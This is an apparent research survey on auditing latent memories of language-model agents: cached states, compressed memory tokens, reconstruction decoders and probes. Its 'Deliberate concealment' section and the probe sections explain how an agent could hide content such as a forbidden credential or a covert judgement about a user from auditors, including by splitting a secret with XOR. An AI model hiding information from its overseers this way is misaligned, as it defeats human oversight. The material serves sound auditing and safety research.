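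In the simpler tests, the code left the cache only a few tokens before the end of the prompt. Mistral 7B scored 97% and Muse Glimmer 30B scored 100%, but the models had processed much of the question while the code was still in the cache, so the states computed for the question could have stored the answer. A harder version removed the code well before the question began. The prompt first announced that a secret would follow a certain marker. The marker and the code came later, followed by neutral filler text. When the question began, the cache held only filler. If the announcement came fewer than 512 tokens before the code, Glimmer still answered correctly 95.4% of the time and Mistral 54.2%. With a longer gap, the figures were 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models did little better than guessing.

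The states of unrelated filler can carry a secret that the model later uses, but some models are much better at this than others. Glimmer and Mistral both have layers that attend only to recent tokens, and their training may have taught them to pass information forward. The five models differ in too many other ways for DeLise and Cromelin to be sure that this explains the difference. They also note that a model's failure to answer does not prove the information is gone, since the states may hold it in a form the model cannot use for that question.

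*AbridgeKV* (2026) describes a similar effect in a system built for compression, which replaces each finished block of reasoning with the cached states of learned tokens. The experimenters planted a value in a block and asked the model for it after one to eight further compressions. The model recalled the value 73% of the time, compared with 98% with the full cache, and never when they removed the learned tokens for that block. Recall did not decline with the number of compressions. The value counts as declared content because it was in the source text, but the result confirms that a model can retrieve an arbitrary fact from a memory people cannot read, long after the system deleted the original text.

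Cached states can also hold conclusions that appear nowhere in the text. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule allowing them to cancel the order only if that status was pending. Li then changed the status and updated only that field's cache entries. Models that answered immediately still acted on the old status, but recomputing everything after the field corrected the decision. The models had already computed the decision while processing the prompt and stored it in the states of later tokens, mostly punctuation and line breaks.

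To check that these states held a conclusion and not just a copy of the status, Li kept the status fixed and changed one word of the rule to reverse the correct action. Copying the later states from one version into the other carried over the decision almost completely, while copying the state of the changed word had almost no effect. In three models, the eight most influential token positions accounted for 74–79% of the decision, and eight random ones for at most 3.5%. The pattern held in four model families.

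Li used ordinary prompts, not compressed memories, but the commas and line breaks in a summary with cached states could likewise hold a judgement that its words never express, such as a decision that a certain file is not worth reading. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they could go back to the updated field, and in an 8-billion-parameter model this was enough to correct the decision. But once a memory has replaced the original text, the agent may have nothing left to check.

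Deleting a passage from a cache can also leave traces of it in the entries that follow. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) cites KVEraser, a deletion method that has to learn how to counteract these traces, as an example. If an agent reads a password and its operator deletes only that part of the cache, the agent may still have access to the password through later entries.

When a reader processes a text summary from scratch, its states depend only on text that is still in context, whereas memory tokens can also carry information from text that has been removed. If a compressor processes a tool output with the user's earlier messages in context, the tokens for that output can also carry information from those messages. An auditor who compares these tokens only with the tool output would be using the wrong source text.

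### When training scores only the later task

Cached states would hold traces of earlier text even if nobody trained the model to compress. Training can add to them, because it usually judges a memory by how well the reader does with it. Let $W$ be the writer, which turns a context $x$ into a memory, and $R$ the reader, which uses the memory to produce an answer. End-to-end training adjusts the writer, and sometimes the reader too, to minimise

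$$\mathcal{L}(R, W) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(R(W(x)),\, y\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is the desired answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for departing from it. Now suppose the writer scrambles its memory with some reversible transformation $T$ and the reader undoes it. The new pair has exactly the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(R \circ T^{-1},\, T \circ W) = \mathcal{L}(R, W).$$

The objective gives the same score to a memory that an outsider could understand and to a scrambled version of it. Which code the pair learns depends on where training starts, what the architecture makes easy and whether any other term in the objective rewards legible memories.

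Some systems restrict this freedom by freezing the model that reads the memory. *Mem-W* (2026), a memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces, trains a compressor to turn past screens and actions into soft tokens for an agent whose weights stay fixed. *Mem-W* explicitly does not aim to add another store that people can read. The compressor must produce vectors that the existing agent responds to, but the cramming experiments show that very different vectors can have the same effect on a frozen model.

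*Memorilla* also uses a frozen reader, and its results suggest how undeclared content can enter through the training data. Its memory module reads the question along with the stored documents and produces 16 memory tokens. The module is trained first on paraphrasing Wikipedia passages, which encourages it to preserve their content, and then on question answering, including examples from the training portions of the benchmarks later used for evaluation. The loss is computed only on the answer, not on the memory tokens. On FactKG, a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, the frozen model answered 84.3% of questions correctly with the memory tokens and 80.4% with all the full documents.

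The documents contained everything relevant, so the memory's higher score cannot come from extra evidence. The evidence in the memory may be better selected and combined. The module could also have learned what answers to such questions tend to look like and encoded this in the vectors, in which case part of the memory's content did not come from any document. It could even have worked out the answer and encoded that. Neither the benchmark score nor a perfect reconstruction of the documents would show an auditor which explanation is right.

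A training objective that ignores legibility leaves content unread but does not favour hiding it. An objective can still favour hiding content, without anyone intending it, if one part rewards memories that look innocent and another rewards including information that does not fit that appearance.

The best-known example predates language-model agents. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One network, $F$, turns a photograph into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map into a photograph. Training penalises maps that a third network can tell from real ones. It also penalises the difference between the original photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $G(F(x))$, with a matching term for maps. The designers hoped this would make the map represent the photograph's content as a real map does.

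The two requirements conflict because many photographs correspond to the same map. A real map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, but rebuilding the photograph requires those details. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the reconstructions contained them anyway. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the area as plain grey, yet the second network reproduced every dot. Increasing the map's contrast revealed a fine pattern across areas that had looked empty.

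They then altered the maps to find where the information was. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, had little effect. Most of the information therefore lay in faint, fine-grained variation, and the visible map contributed little.

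The receiving network also adapted to the code. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the second network produce a photograph the team had chosen. The two networks had become more sensitive to the signal together, although they were trained only to reduce the loss. The authors suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that the networks would not have to hide them in the image. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) later tried to block the signal instead, using a filter that removes fine detail from CycleGAN's synthetic microscope images of cell nuclei. A second network trained on the filtered images became better at outlining nuclei.

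Training an agent's memory can combine the same two pressures. Suppose a developer rewards an agent both for writing summaries that a grader approves as accurate and concise and for succeeding at the rest of the task. Details that help later but lower the grader's score correspond to the dots on the roof. A text summary can carry them in its wording, order and punctuation instead of in faint pixels, and a summary with cached states also has millions of numbers that the grader never sees. Memory tokens without a readable summary have no appearance to keep up, so training creates no pressure to hide anything in them.

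CycleGAN is an imperfect analogy for an agent's memory. Its loss required an exact reconstruction of every photograph, while an agent's reward usually depends on a few facts. Image networks can also adjust each pixel continuously, which makes a faint code easy for gradient descent to find. Reinforcement learning on text provides a much coarser signal. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained a single model to write, search and reread ordinary files as its memory, rewarded only for task success. The paper attributes the model's gains to file-handling habits it already had from pretraining, and does not describe a private code. A model that starts with fluent English also has less need for such a code than a pair of networks trained from scratch.

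Rewarding a model only for its task can still change its memory in ways its designers did not want. When Kontonis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve MEMENTO's accuracy, the model began to write fewer and longer blocks of reasoning. This kept more text in context and defeated the purpose of compression, so they had to cap each block at 7,000 tokens. Since later reasoning attends to the cached states of the summaries, the training could also have rewarded the model for storing more information in those states. The recomputation test used the model from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that happened.

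### Deliberate concealment

Everything described so far can happen without the model intending it. To hide content deliberately, a model would need a motive to keep information for later without showing it, a code the auditor does not know, and a later reader that can decode the content and act on it.

An agent can have a benign motive for keeping undeclared content. If it finds a login credential, for example, it might do better on its task by keeping it, even though the rules for its summaries forbid credentials. A model with a long-term aim that its developers would reject would have a stronger motive, because compression otherwise erases any plans it has made. In either case, the agent has to care, when it compresses its memory, about what a later version of itself will know.

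The writer and reader of a memory often have the same weights, which makes a code easier to set up because they need not agree on anything in advance. A phrase that the writer associates with a certain fact may have the same association for the reader. This advantage applies mainly to text, because a model chooses its words one at a time, while its activations follow from its weights and input. A model that can choose a word for its meaning can't necessarily produce a particular pattern of numbers. In systems such as *Mem-W* and *Memorilla*, a separate module writes the vectors. The agent could influence them only through its actions and the text it produces, and it would have to predict how the module would encode both. These systems leave the most room for training to introduce unreadable content, and probably the least for the agent to conceal content deliberately.

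Hidden content must also affect a reader that starts with only the memory. The reader has to recognise that a passage has a second meaning, or respond to it without noticing. If the memory is compressed repeatedly, each new summary must preserve the content too. If every round preserved a hidden item with a probability of 90%, the item would have only a 35% chance of lasting through ten rounds. The stable recall in *AbridgeKV* does not remove this problem, because that system keeps the cached states of old memory tokens unchanged, while a summary of a summary has to encode the content again.

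Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Despite Instructions* that capable agents can develop covert signals in ordinary messages to each other even when their instructions forbid disclosure. However, none of the studies described so far documents a model deliberately concealing content in a learned memory. Kontonis and colleagues inserted the passcode in MEMENTO themselves, and CycleGAN's networks had no purpose beyond minimizing their loss. Anwar and colleagues designed their training to produce loan summaries that conveyed an applicant's nationality through their tone. These studies were not designed to detect deliberate concealment, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

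In a system like MEMENTO, a model with a motive to hide a fact might be able to do so without inventing a code. It could write the fact in its reasoning just before the summary and leave it out of the summary's text. The cached states would pick up traces of the fact, as they did with the passcode, without the model having to control its activations. It is uncertain whether the model could later recover the fact reliably, since a probe needed thousands of training examples to read the passcode's digits and still missed about a third of them. An auditor who read only the summaries would miss the fact, but could find it in the deleted reasoning if the full transcript had been kept.

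## What reconstruction decoders show and what they leave out

An auditor can inspect a latent memory by turning it back into text. With the stored vectors and the texts they encode, the auditor can train a reconstruction decoder, a model that receives the vectors and predicts the source text. The auditor does not have to guess what the memory might contain. If the decoder can reproduce an unfamiliar source text from the vectors alone, the vectors must contain it.

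### Training a decoder on a frozen writer

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, begins by freezing the writer's weights. Otherwise the writer would learn to produce vectors that suit the decoder, and the test would describe a different memory from the one in use. The frozen writer turns a large set of texts into vectors, and a small trainable layer converts the vectors to the size the decoder expects. Training then adjusts the decoder and this layer to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the source tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ given the memory $M$:

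$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid M).$$

The last step is to score the decoder on texts it did not see in training, so that it cannot succeed by memorising them.

In this version the decoder has only the memory to work from. Many other tests, including the first cramming experiments, make the task easier through teacher forcing, which also gives the decoder the correct preceding tokens.

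Badger tested the procedure on vectors known to contain their source text. An encoder and decoder trained together recovered 91.8% of the tokens in 512-token texts from a single vector. When Badger froze this encoder and trained a new decoder for it, the new decoder recovered 77.0%. These models were masked mixers, an alternative to transformers. With transformers, recovery fell from 43.3% to 33.5% when the decoder was replaced. Badger concludes that the method does not seriously underestimate what a vector holds, but the tokens it misses could include a password or file path that an auditor is looking for.

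Decoders recover far less from models that nobody trained to store text. A trained decoder recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token passages from the final state of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 5.3% in 512-token passages. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that such states almost surely differ for every prompt, so the text could in principle be recovered from them. Badger counts a text as recoverable only if a decoder can learn the task in about 24 hours on one H100, an AI processor. A failed reconstruction therefore shows only that one kind of decoder could not recover the text with one training budget.

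### What a score is worth

A raw loss is hard to compare across models, because guessing a token is harder with a larger vocabulary. Badger therefore divides the loss by that of a decoder that gives every token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ the same probability, and subtracts the result from one. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, use the same measure, the entropy ratio:

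$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{NLL}}{\log |\mathcal{V}|}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. The Llama 3 vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so $\log|\mathcal{V}|$ is 11.76 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A decoder with a loss of 2.0 nats per token would score 0.83, which looks like a nearly complete reconstruction.

However, no trained decoder guesses uniformly. If a decoder ignored the memory but saw the correct preceding tokens, its knowledge of English might bring its loss down to 3.5 nats, which would still score 0.70. Badger's experiments, which used a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, had a similar result. On a copying task with the preceding tokens in view, a system whose memory held little information scored 0.688, almost the same as its 0.684 for predicting ordinary text. Without the preceding tokens, the baseline score is lower but still above zero. Vectors from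 a writer with random weights scored between 0.26 and 0.34, probably in large part because the decoder had learned which tokens are common.

The auditor therefore needs to know how well the decoder does without the memory. The cleanest control is a second decoder with the same design and training, but with a constant in place of every memory. Badger used vectors of ones in a control like this. The difference between the two losses estimates how much usable information the memory provides about each token. In the example above, the difference is 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 nats, or about 2.2 bits. The memory removes 43% of the loss that remains after ordinary guessing, which is much less impressive than 0.83.

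A control that takes less compute is to give the trained decoder the memory of a different text. If the loss hardly changes, the decoder was not using the memory. This works well as a yes-or-no check but less well as a baseline, because the wrong memory will mislead a decoder that relies on memory. The loss can then rise above that of the blank control, and using it as the baseline would exaggerate how much the correct memory contributes.

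A decoder can also ignore a memory that is full of information. Badger took an encoder whose vectors contained nearly all of their source text, froze it, and trained a decoder to copy the text while also seeing the preceding tokens. At first the vectors didn't help. Badger suspects that the decoder learned to guess from the preceding tokens because that was easier than learning to read the vectors. It learned to use the memory only after a first stage of training in which it had nothing else to work from. An auditor who had skipped that stage would have seen no difference between the real memory and a blank one, and might have concluded that the memory was empty.

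*NextMem* (2026) describes a latent memory for agents that can be decoded back into text. An early version was trained without a preliminary text-copying stage, and it did not adequately learn the markers that separate documents from memories. The developers came to suspect that the latent tokens had to be trained progressively instead of all at once.

### New decoders and pretrained ones

An auditor can train the decoder from scratch or start from a pretrained language model. A pretrained decoder can already write, and if it is the agent's own model, it may also decode the agent's vectors well. But it can fill gaps with plausible text. A decoder trained from scratch has less knowledge to fill them with, but it still learns some language from its training texts, so both kinds need the blank control.

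Ye and colleagues used both. They compared their compressor, ComprExIT, with two earlier ones, ICAE (the in-context autoencoder) and 500x, all built on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and all turning 512 tokens into 128 vectors. They first measured how well the pretrained Llama decoder could reproduce the source. Since the compressors had been trained to serve that decoder, a good result might only have meant that the vectors suited it. They therefore froze each compressor and trained a new eight-layer decoder with 158 million parameters, with these results:

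| Compressor | Loss of the new decoder | Entropy ratio | Llama reader's score on questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | 4.294 | 0.635 | 65.9 |
| 500x | 4.176 | 0.645 | 64.5 |
| ComprExIT | 0.639 | 0.946 | 72.9 |

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. A lightly tuned model given the full text scored 73.4, and an untuned model given no text scored 23.3.

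The new decoder recovered most of the text from ComprExIT's vectors. The results for ICAE and 500x are harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues compare them only with a uniform guess, not with a blank memory. A small decoder could plausibly reach a loss of a little over 4 nats just by learning ordinary English, so it may have taken almost nothing from ICAE's vectors. Yet the Llama reader answered questions from those vectors nearly as well as from the full text. The information it used was mostly declared content, which the new decoder could not recover. The comparison is less fair to 500x because its reader normally receives cached keys and values, while the new decoder received only the final activations.

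Pretrained decoders make the opposite mistake of adding things that were never in the source. *When Less is More* (2026) examines compressors of 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters, all paired with the same pretrained decoder. In one example, a passage about the "blue-banded bee" was reconstructed as one about the honey bee. To measure such errors, the experimenters altered well-known facts in the source, such as by saying that Einstein was born in France, and checked whether the reconstruction kept the change. They also asked about details such as who did what to whom.

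At a compression of four to one, the largest Qwen compressor had the best reconstruction score, 0.97 on BLEU, which measures overlapping runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1. But it preserved only 74% of the altered facts and scored 69% on the detailed questions, while a compressor an eighth of its size preserved 84% and scored 83%. *When Less is More* attributes this to larger compressors' tendency to replace unusual facts with familiar ones and to store the gist instead of the wording. An auditor could not tell from the decoder's output alone whether the memory had lost an unusual detail, such as the blue-banded bee, or the decoder had replaced it.

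These errors matter because the content an auditor most wants to find is often hard to predict. A decoder can guess much of a sentence about bees but nothing of a random access key. Badger found that encoders trained on web pages did far worse on sequences of random tokens, and that training on such sequences made no progress. A high average score on prose therefore gives little reassurance that a decoder will recover keys, passwords or codes.

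### What recent memories gave back

*ReconSpan* (Lixing Li, 2026) describes a system that sets how much text each vector holds by testing how much a decoder can recover from it. The decoder works backwards from the newest token, and when it makes its first mistake, the system closes the chunk and starts another. Chunks averaged 6.5 tokens, and the decoder recovered 79.7% of them without error. When the rule allowed one mistake before stopping, the average length rose to 12.3 tokens, and the share of perfect chunks fell to 52.6%. A single vector was enough to reproduce 70% of 8-token passages exactly, but only 2.2% of 32-token passages and none of the 64-token passages.

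ReconSpan also includes separate readers, which are language models trained to work directly from the vectors. As a control, each reader also received the vectors of a different example. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama reader without task-specific training.

| Task | Vectors | Wrong vectors | Original text | Vectors decoded to text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 74.3% | 24.5% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
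| Last word of a passage | 10.0% | 5.5% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| Questions across ten documents | 17.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |

The reader could identify the topic but mostly failed to recover exact words, even though the system's own decoder could print enough of them to answer almost as well as from the original text. Training on the last-word task raised the reader's score to 20.1%, still far below 72.5%. A reconstruction can therefore overstate what an agent gets from its memory, as it did here. It can also understate it, as with ICAE, where the reader used content that a decoder missed.

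However, the two routes used different vectors. For the decoded text, the system encoded each chunk separately. The readers' vectors came from a pass over the whole document, so each could also reflect everything before its chunk. The 79.7% figure therefore applies to vectors that the readers never received, and an auditor who relied on it would not have checked whether the readers' vectors held anything from earlier text.

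In *One Token per Multimodal Evidence*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2026) compress whole sentences of evidence into one or more vectors each and reconstruct them with a decoder based on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The evidence comes from documents, not from an agent's own history. One sentence gives the actress Shirley Temple's dates and several of her professions. With a single vector, the decoder had a loss of 0.226 nats on this sentence, which corresponds to an entropy ratio of 0.98, but it printed "actress greater greater greater greater". The loss was measured with teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct preceding words at each step. As in the cramming experiments, the decoder failed once it had to continue from its own words.

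With eight vectors, the loss fell to 0.062 and the decoder recovered most of the sentence, including both dates, but it changed "dancer, businesswoman" to "dancewoman, and business actress". In another example, the loss was only 0.016, yet the decoder shortened the album title "2014 S/S" to "2014". An auditor should therefore report the average loss and also compare names and numbers one by one in the text the decoder generates on its own.

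The vectors that decoded to gibberish were still useful to the agent's model. An eight-billion-parameter Llama reader answered 34.8% of questions on a standard test exactly when given five of these one-vector memories at a time, compared with 42.0% when given the full text. Zheng and colleagues jointly trained the vectors to reconstruct the source, match questions with relevant evidence, and make the reader respond as it would to the original sentences. Removing the reconstruction objective lowered the average F1 score by 0.5 to 2.2 points, so most of the vectors' value to the reader did not depend on that objective.

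### Conclusions that the decoder never prints

Better decoders and proper controls would fix many of these errors. But reconstruction would still test only whether the source text is in the memory, while an auditor looking for hidden content wants to know what else is there.

At first it may seem that nothing else could be. Let $C$ be everything in the writer's context. If the writer is deterministic, its memory is a function of that context, $M = f(C)$, and for any fact $Y$

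$$I(Y; M \mid C) = 0.$$

But the memory can still hold conclusions, plans or flags that appear nowhere in the text, like the earlier conclusion drawn from test output.

Suppose an agent's log shows, without comment, a user approving nine changes to a program, each within two seconds. The writer stores the log and also sets one coordinate of the memory to record that the user does not read changes before approving them. A later reader can act on that coordinate immediately, for example by no longer explaining risky changes. The reconstruction decoder prints the log word for word, because its training rewards this, and nothing in the printed text reveals the coordinate.

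Improving the decoder does not help, because even a perfect score cannot show whether a memory stores more than is needed to reproduce the source text. Let $M_0$ be a memory from which some decoder recovers the source text perfectly, and let $g(C)$ be any conclusion drawn from the context $C$, harmless or dangerous. A decoder for the larger memory $(M_0, g(C))$ can ignore $g(C)$ and print the same text, so the lowest possible loss for this memory is also zero. A natural language autoencoder at least has the memory itself as its target, since it rebuilds an activation from a verbal description instead of recovering the source text.

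The auditor also has the log and can use it to work out what the writer could have inferred, but not what it did infer. A log of several thousand lines supports an enormous number of inferences, and which ones the writer stores depends on its weights. The auditor would need to know those inferences already to look for them.

Some developers deliberately put derived content into a memory. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) trains a memory for robots with two objectives. A decoder has to reconstruct features of past camera images and the robot's earlier movements, and a second component has to predict, from the memory alone, how far the task has progressed. That progress can't be read directly from any camera image or joint position, so the component that writes the memory has to work it out and store it in a usable form. The developers later discard the decoder and keep the memory. An auditor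 who recovered the decoder and ran it would see past image features and movements but not the estimate of progress.

Other systems do not train their memory to yield text. In *SeDeM* (2026), a small network expands stored vectors into activations that enter the reader partway through its layers, and the training aims for activations that suit the layer they enter. An auditor who wants text from such a memory has to add the reconstruction step. The prefill experiments described earlier suggest that derived content can also arise without any special objective, since ordinary models stored decisions in the states of punctuation marks.

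### Whether a perfect reconstruction leaves any room

A more promising defence of the method is that a compressed memory is small, so if a decoder can recover the whole source from it, there might be no space left for anything else. An auditor can check this by counting bits.

In Zheng and colleagues' system, a sentence takes up about 40 tokens, or at most 680 bits at 17 bits per token. The vector that replaces it has 32,768 bits. Kuratov and colleagues could use only about 2,100 bits of a vector this size, but the sentence would still leave two thirds of that capacity unused. Zheng and colleagues point out that such vectors take more storage than the sentences they replace. The same is true of the compressors that Ye and colleagues compared, which replace 512 tokens of text with 128 vectors. At 3,072 numbers each, those vectors take up about 700 times as many bits as the text. In both cases,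 the compression reduces only the number of positions the memory takes up in the reader's input.

A developer could limit some kinds of undeclared content by shrinking the vectors until they had just enough bits for the source text. If a memory can hold $B$ bits and the source text $X$ takes up $H(X)$ of them, at most $B - H(X)$ bits are left for anything unrelated to that text, such as a passcode from earlier in the conversation. When the difference is zero, a perfect reconstruction rules out the passcode.

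Recovering the source from a full memory does not rule out that the memory also contains a conclusion drawn from the source, because the conclusion may take no extra bits. Suppose an agent sees only four logs, all equally likely, and has two bits of memory. It should continue after logs A and B and stop after logs C and D. If the writer stores the logs as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the memory is full and a decoder can recover every log. But the first bit also gives the decision, and a reader can act on it without working out which log it came from.

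The writer could instead store A as 00, B as 11, C as 01 and D as 10. The reader would then have to compare the two bits to learn the decision, as with the password in the earlier example. Both memories have the same size and reconstruction score, and they differ only in how easily a reader can extract the decision. To measure that difference, an auditor has to choose the decision as a target and train a decoder to predict it.

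## What probes can find and why they miss things

A probe is a decoder that predicts one chosen fact from internal states. Unlike a reconstruction decoder, it can test for a conclusion that never appears in the source text.

### Training a probe on memories

Suppose an agent's rules forbid it to keep login credentials, and an auditor wants to know whether its latent memory records that it saw one. The auditor runs the agent on several thousand tasks, puts a credential into the tool output of half of them, and labels each resulting memory yes or no. From every memory the auditor takes a vector $h$ at the same place, such as the last memory token at layer 20. A linear probe gives the probability

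$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to make the correct labels more probable. A small neural probe adds a layer of intermediate units,

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma\big(v \cdot g(Wh + c) + b\big),$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can only add up evidence from separate coordinates, while a neural probe can also respond to combinations of them.

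The auditor then scores the probe on memories not used in training. If the probe's target is the credential itself, the test credentials must also be new, as Kontonis and colleagues ensured with their passcodes. As a control, the auditor trains the same kind of probe on memories the agent wrote before the credential appeared. This probe should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the two groups of tasks differ in some other way, perhaps because most of the credential tasks involve servers.

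An auditor looking for undeclared content also needs to know how well a classifier does with only the visible text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) made this comparison for an agent based on Qwen3-8B, using linear probes on the agent's ordinary activations to predict which files were locked. The probes had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.79, and a simple classifier based on the words in the transcript scored 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model keeps track of the locks. Both methods did well just after a lock's value appeared in the text and much worse five turns later.

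Comparing a system with a simpler one can also change how we interpret a high probe score. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examines four agents that pass hidden states to each other instead of text. Linear probes identified the task and each agent's role almost perfectly. They also predicted whether the answer would be correct, but they did this equally well for a single agent working alone, so this signal did not come from the agents' communication.

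### When the probe does the computing

A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

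| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large neural probe gained only a tenth of a point on the real task but was far better at memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

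The same problem can arise with an agent's memories. If a coding agent works on 200 programs, a probe may learn to recognise each program and memorise which ones involved a credential. An auditor can check for this by giving each program a random label and measuring how well the probe learns those labels. A more direct safeguard is to test the probe only on programs it wasn't trained on.

Low selectivity does not always make a probe worse. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why researchers should penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. The paper recommends more complex probes because simple ones can miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. This accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language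 model.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs instead of only its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each with $K$ possible values. Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. She sends the first block without any help from a probe. Both then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to shorten the code for the next block. The total number of bits is

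$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after $i$ blocks. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the probe learns quickly and the later blocks take few bits.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger neural probe. At ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Without any activations, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits. Accuracy was misleading at the layer below, where the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, even though the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones only 173. A second version of the method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights,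 gave similar results.

These controls do not settle which probe an auditor should use. A strong probe better shows whether a memory contains information about a fact, because the agent that reads the memory can also use a large network to decode it. But a strong probe can compute an answer from the source text in the memory, so its success does not show that the writer had already computed it. A short description length, by contrast, suggests that the memory contains the answer in an easily readable form.

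Even when a probe finds information in the memory, the agent might not use it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats probing mainly as a way to locate information, not as evidence of what causes a model's behaviour.

### Causes of a miss

The simplest reason a probe misses something is that it was trained to detect something else. A probe for credentials will correctly return "no" for a memory that contains no credentials but records that the user approves changes without reading them. An auditor can train more probes to cover more facts, but this also produces more false alarms. If each probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hundred probes for facts that are not in the memory will produce about five.

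For some questions, the auditor has **no labels** to train on. In the earlier example of the user who approved nine changes within seconds, the auditor can label memories by whether the log contains quick approvals, but not by whether the writer concluded that the user wasn't reading the changes. A probe trained on those labels may find only the approvals. The auditor can plant a credential and label memories by it, but can't plant a plan that the agent forms by itself.

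The probe may also be **too weak** for the way the memory encodes the fact. Linear probes can extract a lot from ordinary caches. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), a linear map from the cached vector to a word embedding, followed by a search for the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, typically identified 50–80% of tokens, and at least 20% even at the worst layer. But this shows only that the current token's identity is easy to read. A conclusion drawn from thousands of tokens may be encoded in a more complicated way. A larger probe can learn more complicated encodings, but it usually needs more labelled memories.

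Probes can also miss content that is spread over many positions or layers. In Li's experiment with order statuses, a linear probe could read the decision from the tokens after the status field, so an auditor who concentrated on the field would have looked in the wrong place. The probe also found the original status in those later tokens, so its success alone could not show whether the model was using the decision or the original status.

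Feeding the whole memory into one probe can instead cause overfitting. In Qwen3-8B, a 194-token summary leaves about 14 million numbers in the cache. With only a few thousand labelled memories, a probe can find accidental patterns in these numbers that fit the training labels perfectly but fail on new memories. Auditors therefore average the vectors, select some of them or reduce their dimension, and any of these steps can discard the content they are looking for.

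### A bit stored in two parts

Content can also escape a probe because its **parts have no meaning separately**. Let $s$ be a secret bit and $r$ a random bit that is independent of it. The memory stores $r$ in one place and

$$a = s \oplus r$$

in another, where $\oplus$ is XOR, an operation that gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. All four cases are equally likely:

| Secret $s$ | Random bit $r$ | Stored bit $a$ |
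|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When $a$ is 0, the secret is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and the same is true when $a$ is 1. A probe that sees only $a$ is therefore right 50% of the time, however large it is and however much data it has. A probe that sees only $r$ does no better. But a probe that sees both and can compute XOR is right 100% of the time. In terms of mutual information,

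$$I(s; a) = 0, \qquad I(s; r) = 0, \qquad I(s; a, r) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

A linear probe given both bits still fails, as in the earlier password example. A straight boundary can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, or 75%.

An auditor who suspects such an encoding does not know where the parts are. A 194-token summary in a 36-layer model has 6,984 places to look, one for each token at each layer, which makes about 24 million pairs to check. If the writer splits the secret into three parts in the same way, no two parts reveal anything, and there are about 57 billion sets of three to check. A neural probe that reads all the places at once avoids this search, but it has to learn from the labelled examples which parts to combine.

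The random bit $r$ may not be in the memory. If the agent gets $r$ from its system prompt, the memory holds only $a$, and no analysis of the memory alone can recover $s$. The auditor would have to give the probe everything the agent has when it reads the memory.

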